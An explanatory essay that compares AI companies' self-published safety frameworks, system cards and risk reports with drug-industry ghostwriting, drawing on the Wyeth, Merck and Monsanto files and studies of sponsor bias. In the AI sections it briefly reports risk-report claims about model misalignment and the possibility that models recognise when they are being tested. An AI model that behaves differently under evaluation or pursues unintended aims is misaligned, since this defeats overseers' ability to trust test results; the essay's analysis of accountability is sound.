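# Who writes AI companies' safety reports, and what medicine's ghostwriting reforms can teach

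## Background: trial papers and AI safety reports

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write most of the public evidence about whether those models are safe. They choose the tests, run most of them, and publish the results under their own names on their own websites. In medicine, drug companies similarly used to control many of the journal papers that reported trials of their own drugs, and some of those papers appeared under the names of academics who had done little of the work. Lawsuits later opened the companies' files to outsiders. Journal editors, regulators and legislators responded with rules on authorship, disclosure, access to data and the advance registration of trials, and researchers have since measured the effects of several of those rules. AI developers' reports have no comparable record yet, which is the main reason to look at medicine's.

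### How a drug trial becomes a journal paper

A trial's sponsor is the company that starts it, pays for it or controls it. Under the international standard for trials on people, which the European Medicines Agency publishes as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the sponsor's tasks include the trial's design and financing, the choice of investigators, data handling and the final reports. Investigators are the doctors who run the trial in hospitals and clinics. They ask participants for consent, follow the trial plan, oversee participants' medical care and keep records. An ethics committee reviews the plan on the participants' behalf.

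That plan, the protocol, fixes the question, who may take part, how investigators will measure benefit and harm, and how statisticians will analyse the data. The guideline's outline of a protocol also has a heading for publication policy, so a sponsor and its investigators can settle who may publish what before the first patient enrols. The people who write protocols tend to go uncredited. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, discussed a study of 44 company-initiated trials in which only five protocols named an author. Every author named was an employee of the sponsor, and none was mentioned in the published papers, even in the acknowledgements.

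When the trial ends, the data go to the sponsor, whose own statisticians may do the analysis. The sponsor gives a long, detailed clinical study report to the drug regulator, the public body that decides whether the drug may go on sale. Doctors mostly read a much shorter paper in a medical journal. The paper's authors may write it themselves, or a professional medical writer may draft it. According to Wager, such writers are more often freelancers or staff at communications agencies, so they usually didn't write the protocol. The journal's editor then sends the manuscript to outside experts for peer review. They generally judge it without seeing the patient data.

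Readers who cannot check a paper's data rely on its authors' names. *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009) is a debate between the Danish researcher Peter Gøtzsche, an editor and a group of medical writers. In it, Gøtzsche recalled a colleague's remark that in his country it mattered more to know a paper's authors than its methods, because some professors would lend their names to almost anything for enough money.

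### Ghost authors, guest authors and acknowledged writers

Suppose a company tests a new blood pressure drug. Ruth, a statistician on its staff, analyses the results. The company pays Tom, a writer at an agency, to turn her tables into a manuscript. It then invites Professor Lind, a well-known cardiologist who had no part in the trial, to be the author. Lind reads the draft, changes two sentences and sends it to a journal. The journal publishes it under Lind's name alone.

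Ruth and Tom are ghost authors because they did substantial work on a paper that does not name them as authors. Lind is a guest author because he is named in the byline but did too little to qualify. *A guide to applying the Good Publication Practice 3 guidelines*, a handbook for people who prepare medical publications in the Asia-Pacific region, links guest authorship to the wish to borrow a person's reputation. It uses the term gift authorship for bylines given as thanks or in hope of a favour.

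How much work is enough is a matter of convention. Many journals take theirs from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to getting, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
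- final approval of the version that the journal publishes
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

Lind fails the first condition. Ruth meets it, and ICMJE says that anyone who does should get the chance to take part in the reviewing, drafting and approval. A company therefore can't keep her off the byline by never showing her the manuscript. The last condition matters most for AI companies because it makes a person responsible for the claims. ICMJE bars chatbots from bylines for the same reason, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy.

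Tom's position is harder to classify. If the paper had ended with a line stating that Tom, of such-and-such agency, drafted the manuscript and that the company paid him, he would be an openly acknowledged medical writer. Read strictly, the definition of a ghost would still cover him, since he isn't named as an author, but most editors would not call him one. Gøtzsche, too, defines ghost authorship as a substantial contribution that the manuscript never mentions. ICMJE holds that help with writing does not by itself make someone an author and belongs in the acknowledgements.

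The debaters disagreed about whether acknowledging the writers is enough. Karen Woolley and four other medical writers wanted journals to require disclosure and otherwise leave the writers alone. They argued that lack of time to write is one of the main reasons results never reach a journal, so banning professional help might leave more trials unpublished. Gøtzsche wanted journals to make the writers authors. He thought nobody can write up a trial without judging and interpreting its data, and asked, "if a cook isn't cooking, what is a cook then doing?" Wager, one of the four, had granted two years earlier that drafting arguably always involves some interpretation. Her point was that many writers do not feel able to take public responsibility for a study they only wrote up. That seems true of Tom, and it leaves open who does take responsibility.

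Even with an honest line about Tom, Lind would still be a guest author, and the company would still have done the analysis. Jerome Kassirer, the editor in the debate, was describing cases like this when he wrote of lesser degrees of ghost involvement. A sponsor may collect and hold all of a trial's data, supply the only statisticians and the finished tables, draft the complete manuscript, or keep the final say on the conclusions by contract. It can do any of these without putting a false name in the byline. Editors are still working on the problem, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on authors' access to data and revised its guidance on agreements with sponsors.

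### What AI developers publish

Developers' safety documents come in three main types, and they appear at different times.

A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability or risk that calls for a response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, the company plans to block dangerous requests with filters, control who gets exemptions, and protect the model against theft. The framework exists before any particular model does, but Anthropic revises it, and published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the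 original version, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic did not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Much of a card consists of safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause harm. The developer also uses the card to apply the framework's thresholds to the model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treated three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none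 reached that level in AI self-improvement. Developers publish cards frequently, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists them for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, along with addenda for updates to models already on sale.

A risk report is a periodic written argument about the combined risk from a developer's models, rather than the risk from a single release. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each must cover all publicly available models, plus any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. It must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The form is closer to a legal brief than to a laboratory report. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (models acting on aims that their makers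 did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company's own list of possible dangers is sufficient.

These reports have several audiences. A card is for customers and outside researchers who want to know about one model. A risk report goes to the company's board and staff as well as to the public, and Anthropic promises an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees. Journalists read these reports for news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model. The article also reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

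State officials also read these documents, now that the law requires parts of them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this information in a system card. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses almost the same words and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither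 text requires developers to name the people who wrote the documents.

### Hidden and open company authorship

It would be unfair to call a system card ghostwritten, because the company openly presents it as its own. The professor's name on Lind's paper hid the company from readers who would have read the paper differently had they known. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 has the company's web address on its title page and uses "we" in its summary. Readers therefore know whose judgement it is and can discount it accordingly, and California knows which company to take action against if a statement in it is materially false.

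The card has corporate authorship, meaning that it is published under an organisation's name and no individual is answerable for particular claims. The practice dates back to the earliest peer-reviewed papers, in the late seventeenth century, which were generally anonymous and published in the name of the sponsor, which Wager notes was usually the church or the king. Medicine has since moved away from it. A large research group may still publish under a group name, but ICMJE wants the paper to identify the members who take responsibility as authors, and each of them must file a disclosure form. A document signed only by a company does not meet that standard. When Anthropic writes that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties", readers cannot tell from the company's name alone who reached that judgement, or whether the staff who ran the tests would have worded it the same way.

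The underlying problem in both fields is that the party with most to gain from a favourable result chooses the tests, holds the data and words the conclusion, whoever is named as author. Kassirer's list of lesser ghost involvement describes an ordinary system card fairly well, with the developer in the sponsor's place. In one respect developers have more control than sponsors ever had, because they can do the testing, analysis, drafting and publishing themselves. A trial passes through an ethics committee, hospital investigators, a journal and a regulator, and several of these can reject it. California's section requires a developer to publish before or at release, but does not make the release wait for anyone's approval.

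Other differences favour the developers. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, so developers can justify some redactions in a way that a drug company hiding side effects could not. Developers also publish things that do them no commercial good. Anthropic raised its own risk estimate, and it listed as a limitation of its August report that its models might recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. These admissions are some evidence of candour, but an outsider can't tell from them what the company chose to leave out.

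To judge whether a reform from medicine would help in AI, we need to know what it measurably changed in medicine, what made it work or fail, and whether the same condition exists in AI. A rule may change little in practice. Wager concluded in 2007 that researchers widely ignored the ICMJE's authorship criteria, which the committee had by then revised several times. When a reform does work, it is often because an outside body has power over the company. A journal editor can send back a manuscript that leaves out who did the analysis, but a developer that publishes on its own website has no editor to satisfy. Outsiders were also needed to measure the problem. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, the study of 44 trials behind Wager's article, could identify missing authors because a Danish research ethics committee held the protocols and provided them. The equivalent for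 an AI safety evaluation would be a test plan held by someone who does not work for the developer.

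## How drug companies produced papers signed by academics

Most of what outsiders know about how companies produced these papers comes from lawsuits, because a paper that a professor only signed looks much like one the professor wrote, and the few people who know the difference rarely gain anything by revealing it. The fullest record concerns hormone therapy for the menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancer in women taking Prempro, a pill that combines two hormones, oestrogen and a progestin. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the litigation, and the court unsealed about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to trace how Wyeth produced its articles. She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, so she was not a neutral reader, but she quotes the documents at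 length and anyone can look them up.

### Wyeth and DesignWrite

The process began with a publication plan, which listed the articles and conference posters a company wanted and the marketing message for each. Wyeth hired several agencies for this work and dealt most closely with DesignWrite. In its 1997 plan for Wyeth's oestrogen products, DesignWrite noted that doctors rely heavily on journal articles for credible information. It offered to help decide which data to present, recruit the authors and choose the journals. Wyeth's marketing department met monthly to discuss publications, and in 2002 management asked for more positive publications, with at least one study a month.

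None of this work required an academic. Wyeth, like any sponsor, already had the data for papers on its own trials. Review articles, which summarise existing studies and often advise doctors what to do, required no patient data, only someone to choose which studies to stress. These articles were useful because American law forbids a company to promote a drug for uses the regulator has not approved, but the regulator did not treat journal articles as promotion. DesignWrite's reviews could therefore suggest, as Wyeth's advertisements could not, that oestrogen might help to prevent Alzheimer's disease or improve ageing skin.

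DesignWrite's writers produced a first draft and sent it to Wyeth. They worked the company's comments into a second draft and sent that to the academic. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped to submit. The agency charged $25,000 for each of four papers on trials of low-dose Prempro, and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing. But they gained a publication, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which discusses the same files, points out that academic prestige and promotion depend on publications.

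In at least one case, a paper's message was decided before its author was chosen. Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 list John Eden as the suggested author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter was instructed, on the assignment form, to discuss why progestins might not be responsible. The paper appeared under Eden's name in May 2003 and described the epidemiological results as inconsistent. The year before, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had shown that hormone therapy raises the risk of breast cancer.

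Some of the academics did real work. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, told one of them, Sandra Leiblum, that the agency would act as her postdocs and that she would have complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors in what the agency sent her, and thought it said too much about hormones and too little about relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she asked for. Another author tried and failed to have the ghostwriter credited as a co-author. Fugh-Berman thinks the company generally allowed revisions if they didn't change the marketing message. When an author wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss, for instance, those at a planning meeting agreed on condition that it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective treatment.

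One academic submitted a manuscript without asking. DesignWrite then gave him an updated draft, and he agreed to include its revisions where possible. An academic could also refuse to sign, but the company could then offer the text to somebody else. When colleagues wanted to reuse some old papers, Gerald Burr of Wyeth advised them to give the new authors the version from before the original author's changes, on the grounds that "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication".

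In 2003, Wyeth's marketing staff also wanted the metabolic results left out of the main trial paper on a new hormone combination, because including them would cause problems with the drug's label and make the paper useless for promotion. Control of the data matters most for this kind of omission, because a journal's reviewers can object to a slanted sentence but are unlikely to ask about measurements they don't know exist.

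Journal editors were the only people independent of Wyeth who could reject a paper. The files show that papers were ghostwritten for 18 journals, including the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*. When reviewers raised objections, DesignWrite's writers often drafted the replies. One reviewer wanted to change a sentence that said there was no definitive causal link between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer, and the writers replied that the interpretation was "well documented".

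Sponsored supplements, separate issues that bear a journal's name, gave the company even more control. In 2001, Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for a meeting on breast health, a supplement based on the talks, and accreditation so that doctors could earn education credits by reading it. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. Readers were told that Wyeth had given an "unrestricted educational grant" and that the opinions were the authors' own, but they were not told about DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article. Fugh-Berman thinks such articles almost certainly contributed to the widespread use of hormone therapy. That is plausible, although the documents don't show how many prescriptions resulted from the articles.

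### Merck and rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of cardiovascular disease. Here too, lawsuits gave researchers access to the company's files, and Joseph Ross and colleagues published a case study of them in *JAMA* in 2008. Langdon-Neuner (2008) reports in *Medical Ghost-Writing* that Merck hired ghostwriters to produce favourable articles, although its own scientists had suspected from the beginning that the drug promoted blood clots. One named author later said he had never seen any revision of his paper, and another said he had little to do with the research.

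Merck also asked the outside researchers on one study it sponsored to hedge their findings, and they changed their manuscript to do so. A rule against ghostwriters would not have prevented this.

Langdon-Neuner also describes a list of papers that an agency kept for Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline. Some were complete except for the author, listed as "TBD" (to be determined). The agency's writers had produced 55 of the 85 papers, and only two papers included any declaration of help with writing. Another ghostwriter had instructions to replace the names of company employees in each manuscript's file properties with those of the official authors.

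An academic's refusal to sign a paper did not always prevent its publication. A company sent the psychiatrist David Healy a finished review article for his signature. He thought it exaggerated what the drug could do, and sent back his own version. The company told him his version lacked some important commercial points, and its original later appeared in a journal under another scientist's name.

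### The glyphosate safety review

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review whose whole purpose was to judge whether the weedkiller Roundup was safe, which makes it closer to a system card than any of these papers. It concluded that Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, posed no health risk to people under present and expected conditions of use. None of the three worked for Monsanto, Roundup's maker.

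Monsanto's emails suggest that its staff did much of the work on a 2000 review of Roundup's safety. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a May 2000 email in which Lisa Drake, a Monsanto government affairs official, thanked seven colleagues for three years of work that included "writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". The company planned to use the review to defend Roundup worldwide and distinguish it from generic versions. In 2015, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested that staff write another paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 paper this way.

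The Heydens email became public in 2017, through a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, did not retract the paper until 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that it took so long because nobody had complained to him directly. Two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, did so in July 2025. They had found that the paper was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate, and that people kept citing it without criticism after the email came out.

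The retraction notice went online in late November 2025, although Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the retraction to 5 December. Van den Berg retracted the paper mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without being listed as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer rested only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies existed, and he raised possible conflicts of interest. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to him. The notice took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer.

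Sixty-six researchers want the retraction reversed. Their paper, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), argues that the editor identified no scientific error. They write that the missing studies belonged to other companies, that Monsanto could not have shared them, and that the original paper disclosed the omission. They also point out that regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions, and that Williams's medical school found no evidence of ghostwriting. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that any ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and that its reviewers had understood the original paper's declaration of interests. Ten of the 66 researchers disclosed jobs, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate.

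These are good reasons to think that the case for glyphosate's safety does not depend on this paper, but they are much less relevant to who wrote it. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), Borgert, who organised the editorial and has worked for Monsanto, said that if Heydens had described events correctly, the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors even by the standards of the time. He would not call it ghostwriting, because the paper had acknowledged them. It thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for discussions, and it named key staff. A reader could tell from this that Monsanto had helped, but hardly that it might have written the text.

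Some of the supporting literature is now also in dispute. The editorial cites a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, one of the 66 signatories, as confirming the 2000 paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), Taylor & Francis is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Greim's review openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author, and another of its authors stands by it. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) relays an allegation by *Mother Jones*, based on an internal EPA memo, that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper and kept relying on it without telling the public.

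A more detailed study of Monsanto's emails suggests that outright ghostwriting was not the company's usual method. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) examined three review articles and a five-article journal supplement. It found clear evidence in only two cases that people not listed as authors had drafted the text. It found no outside author who had done too little to deserve credit. More often, Monsanto influenced the content in subtler ways, and the published credits understated its role. Apart from the supplement, the articles complied with their journals' disclosure rules.

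Readers of the 2000 review could not check its conclusions about cancer because the studies behind them were unpublished and held by Monsanto. This part of the case applies most directly to AI, since developers likewise hold their internal tests.

### How common ghost authorship was

Court files cover only companies that were sued, so they don't show how common these practices were. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* is the best attempt at a direct count. Its researchers started with the 274 trial protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of these trials, 102 had led to publications, and companies had initiated 44 of those. The researchers compared the protocol for each of the 44 with the main published paper. They counted someone as a ghost author if that person had written the protocol, analysed the data or written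 the manuscript but the paper did not mention them, even in the acknowledgements.

The researchers found ghost authors in 33 of the 44 trials (75%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 87%). When they also counted people who were thanked in a paper but should have been listed as authors, the figure rose to 40 trials (91%). In 31 trials, the ghost authors they could identify were statisticians. The typical ghost author in this sample was therefore someone like Ruth, who analysed the data, rather than a hired writer like Tom. That may partly reflect the method, since the protocols never mentioned medical writers and the researchers had little other information.

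In 26 of the protocols, the company stated that it would analyse the data or write up the results, and none gave the doctors running the trial a part in the analysis. Still, the company's involvement was often visible, since 28 of the 44 papers listed at least one of its employees as an author.

Surveys of authors give much lower figures. In 1998, Annette Flanagin and colleagues reported on a confidential survey about 809 articles in six medical journals. The Danish study gives the share of those articles with ghost authors as 13%, while *Ghostwriters in the scientific world* (Yadav and Rawal, 2018) gives it as up to 11%. Yadav and Rawal also cite a review of six surveys whose results ranged from 0.9% to 24.1%. The six apparently include a 2011 survey by Joseph Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues.

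Part of the gap arises because the surveys relied on answers from the named authors, and anyone who signed a ghostwritten paper has a reason not to admit it. About three in ten of those Flanagin surveyed did not respond. Flanagin's survey covered editorials, reviews and opinion pieces as well as research reports, whereas the Danish study covered only trials that companies had started. Statisticians also get credit more often outside industry. In a survey of authors who had submitted manuscripts, mostly not about randomised trials, to two leading journals, statisticians and similar specialists who had contributed significantly were named as authors 86% of the time. Only three of the 44 Danish papers had a statistician among their authors. The surveys and the Danish study can therefore both be roughly right about what they measured. The Danish figure is the better guide for company trials,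 although the sample is small and the protocols are more than thirty years old.

In a 2006 study of these trials, most of the same researchers had already found that the protocols commonly restricted the doctors' right to publish. Protocols from 2004 contained similar restrictions, so a decade of growing concern about authorship had apparently changed little. A doctor who deserves authorship may still be unable to publish a paper without the sponsor's agreement.

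### The case for professional medical writers

Professional medical writers object to being classed with ghostwriters. Langdon-Neuner, who edited the European Medical Writers Association's journal, writes that companies generally hire writers because researchers are busy and rarely trained to write up large trials, not to deceive anyone. The medical writers in the debate that Gøtzsche and colleagues published in 2009 added that a professional can help authors who write poorly in English or do not know a journal's reporting requirements. They also said that some authors disclose a writer's help only because the writer tells them to.

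The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. The writers cited figures suggesting that about half of medical research results, and 23% of industry-sponsored trials, are never fully published. These figures show a real problem, but they don't show that paying for writers reduces it. The argument also applies better to trial reports than to the agencies' other work. Patients who take part in a trial have a claim to see its results published, but no one had a similar claim to the 20 review articles that Wyeth assigned to DesignWrite in 1997.

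The 2003 guidelines on good publication practice for drug companies called it inappropriate for medical writers to prepare the first draft of an editorial or opinion piece, but allowed it for trial reports if the authors decided the content and acknowledged the help. In 1998 David Sharp, a former editor of *The Lancet*, accepted help with translation and language, but wanted to outlaw first drafts that the writer's employer sees before the named author does, such as those DesignWrite sent to Wyeth first.

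## How much sponsor control changed the published results

The court files show that companies steered particular papers, but not how much this changed the medical literature as a whole. To find out, some researchers have compared journal papers with the fuller data that companies had to give regulators, and others have compared company-funded trials with trials that had other funding. Most of these studies point to a bias in the sponsor's favour, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the method, and very few of the studies examine ghostwriting specifically.

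### Four routes to a favourable paper

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the points at which a sponsor can influence a study. Most fall into four groups: the choice of question and comparator, the choice of analysis, non-publication, and the wording of the conclusion, which can include "spin".

The comparator in a trial is the placebo or rival drug that the other patients receive. A sponsor can choose a weak rival, or a good rival at the wrong dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Two doctors read abstracts from 30 company-funded trials, with the drugs' names masked and without knowing who had paid, and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the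 sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid.

Doses may explain some of this. Several trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that 4 to 8 mg was the best range and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues thought most of the flaws they found were subtle, and they had no proof that any flaw had changed a result.

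A sponsor can also choose an easier question. In a non-inferiority trial, a company only has to show that its drug is not worse than a rival by more than a set margin. Heres and colleagues criticised two trials in which a drug could pass with just over 60% of its rival's effect. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco and colleagues, 2015) sampled trials from 2011 that compared treatments directly. Of the 57 company-funded trials that set out to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

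A trial's result also depends on which patients the statistician counts. Suppose 100 patients start taking a drug, 40 recover, and 30 drop out without recovering. The recovery rate is 40% if she counts everyone who started, and 57% if she counts only those who finished. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, 2011) cites a review of antidepressant trials, which found that the journal papers mostly left out the dropouts, while the analyses that companies had to submit to the regulator included them.

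A sponsor needs no statistical skill to leave a trial unpublished, and doctors can't take account of a trial that never reached a journal. Sponsors can also change a paper's message through its wording, without changing any numbers. Langdon-Neuner describes ghostwriters who were told what to emphasise and what to play down, including one who was given a list of company-approved phrases. Animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, suggest that a paper's wording can be more favourable than its results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller benefits than other studies did. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the statin's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others, though this difference may be due to chance.

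A hired writer like Tom, from the invented example of the blood pressure drug, works mostly on the wording. He can also decide which of the finished tables to mention first, which comes close to choosing the analysis, and in a review article he can choose which studies to cite. But the protocol fixed the comparator before he arrived, and he can't suppress a trial. A ghost statistician like Ruth has more influence over the result because she does the analysis.

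### How 51% positive became 94%

The clearest measurement comes from *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), which uses the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and must state beforehand what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it submits the results and raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own checks. The files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

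Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. To find a paper on each trial, the researchers searched databases and reference lists, contacted the manufacturers and, as a last resort, sent them certified letters with a deadline for replying.

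They noted whether the FDA had judged each trial positive on its primary outcome, the main measure chosen in advance. They called a trial "questionable" if it was neither positive nor clearly negative, for example if it failed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several lesser ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Paper agreed with the FDA | Paper presented the trial as positive anyway | No paper found |
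|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read every paper would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) would have looked positive. The FDA had judged 37 of those 48 positive, and the papers had recast the other 11 as positive.

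It took both non-publication and recasting to make the literature look almost unanimous. If the same 23 trials had stayed unpublished but every paper had matched the FDA's assessment, 37 of 51 papers, or 73%, would have been positive. If all 74 trials had been published but results had still been recast in the same 11 papers, the figure would have been 66%.

In all 11 trials, the drug had failed to beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on the primary outcome. Nine of the papers left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another measure. Each paper presented its positive finding as if it had been the main one all along, a practice researchers call outcome switching. A writer could do this only with an alternative analysis available and a sponsor willing to use it.

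The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as an effect size, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread (standard deviation) of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. If scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' average advantage over placebo would rise from about 2.5 points to about 3.3. The effect size increased for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

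For the trials that reached a journal, the FDA's data give an effect size of 0.37. So leaving out the other trials accounts for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the way papers reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

Every drug still beat placebo when the researchers pooled its trials, so the literature exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Because they excluded papers that combined several trials, they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in some form. They looked only at benefits, although companies can also report harms selectively, as critics said Merck had done with rofecoxib. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues later repeated the analysis for newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent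 efficacy* (2022).

### Company trials against other trials

One class of drugs might be unusual, but the standard reference for medicine as a whole is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

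Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 independent studies had a favourable result, about 76 in every 100 company studies would. Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show whether company and independent studies differed.

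Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the company studies were worse science. They used the standard checks for problems in a trial, such as whether chance really decided who got which treatment, whether doctors could guess the next patient's group, and whether too many people dropped out. Company studies did no worse on these checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. The researchers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias.

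This makes sense because most of the checks concern how well researchers carried out a trial. A properly randomised and blinded trial can still give the rival drug at too low a dose, and the checks can't detect unpublished trials. On wording, the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in company studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers had looked at this.

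### Whether sponsorship was the cause

Lundh and colleagues wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than their data can support, because they mostly compared trials of different products. Companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs that are likely to work, while a government agency may fund trials of doubtful ones. Company trials also tend to be bigger, which makes them more likely to detect a real benefit. Flacco and colleagues found no strong link between a trial's size and a favourable result, so size may not matter much here, but the choice of drugs and comparators might.

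*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that 85% of industry-funded trials of biologics, a class of drugs derived from living cells, met their main goal, against 67% of other trials. The gaps were smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at trials that compared the drug with another active treatment and trials that compared it with a placebo or nothing. However, only 37 of the trials had no industry funding, so each separate comparison included few of them.

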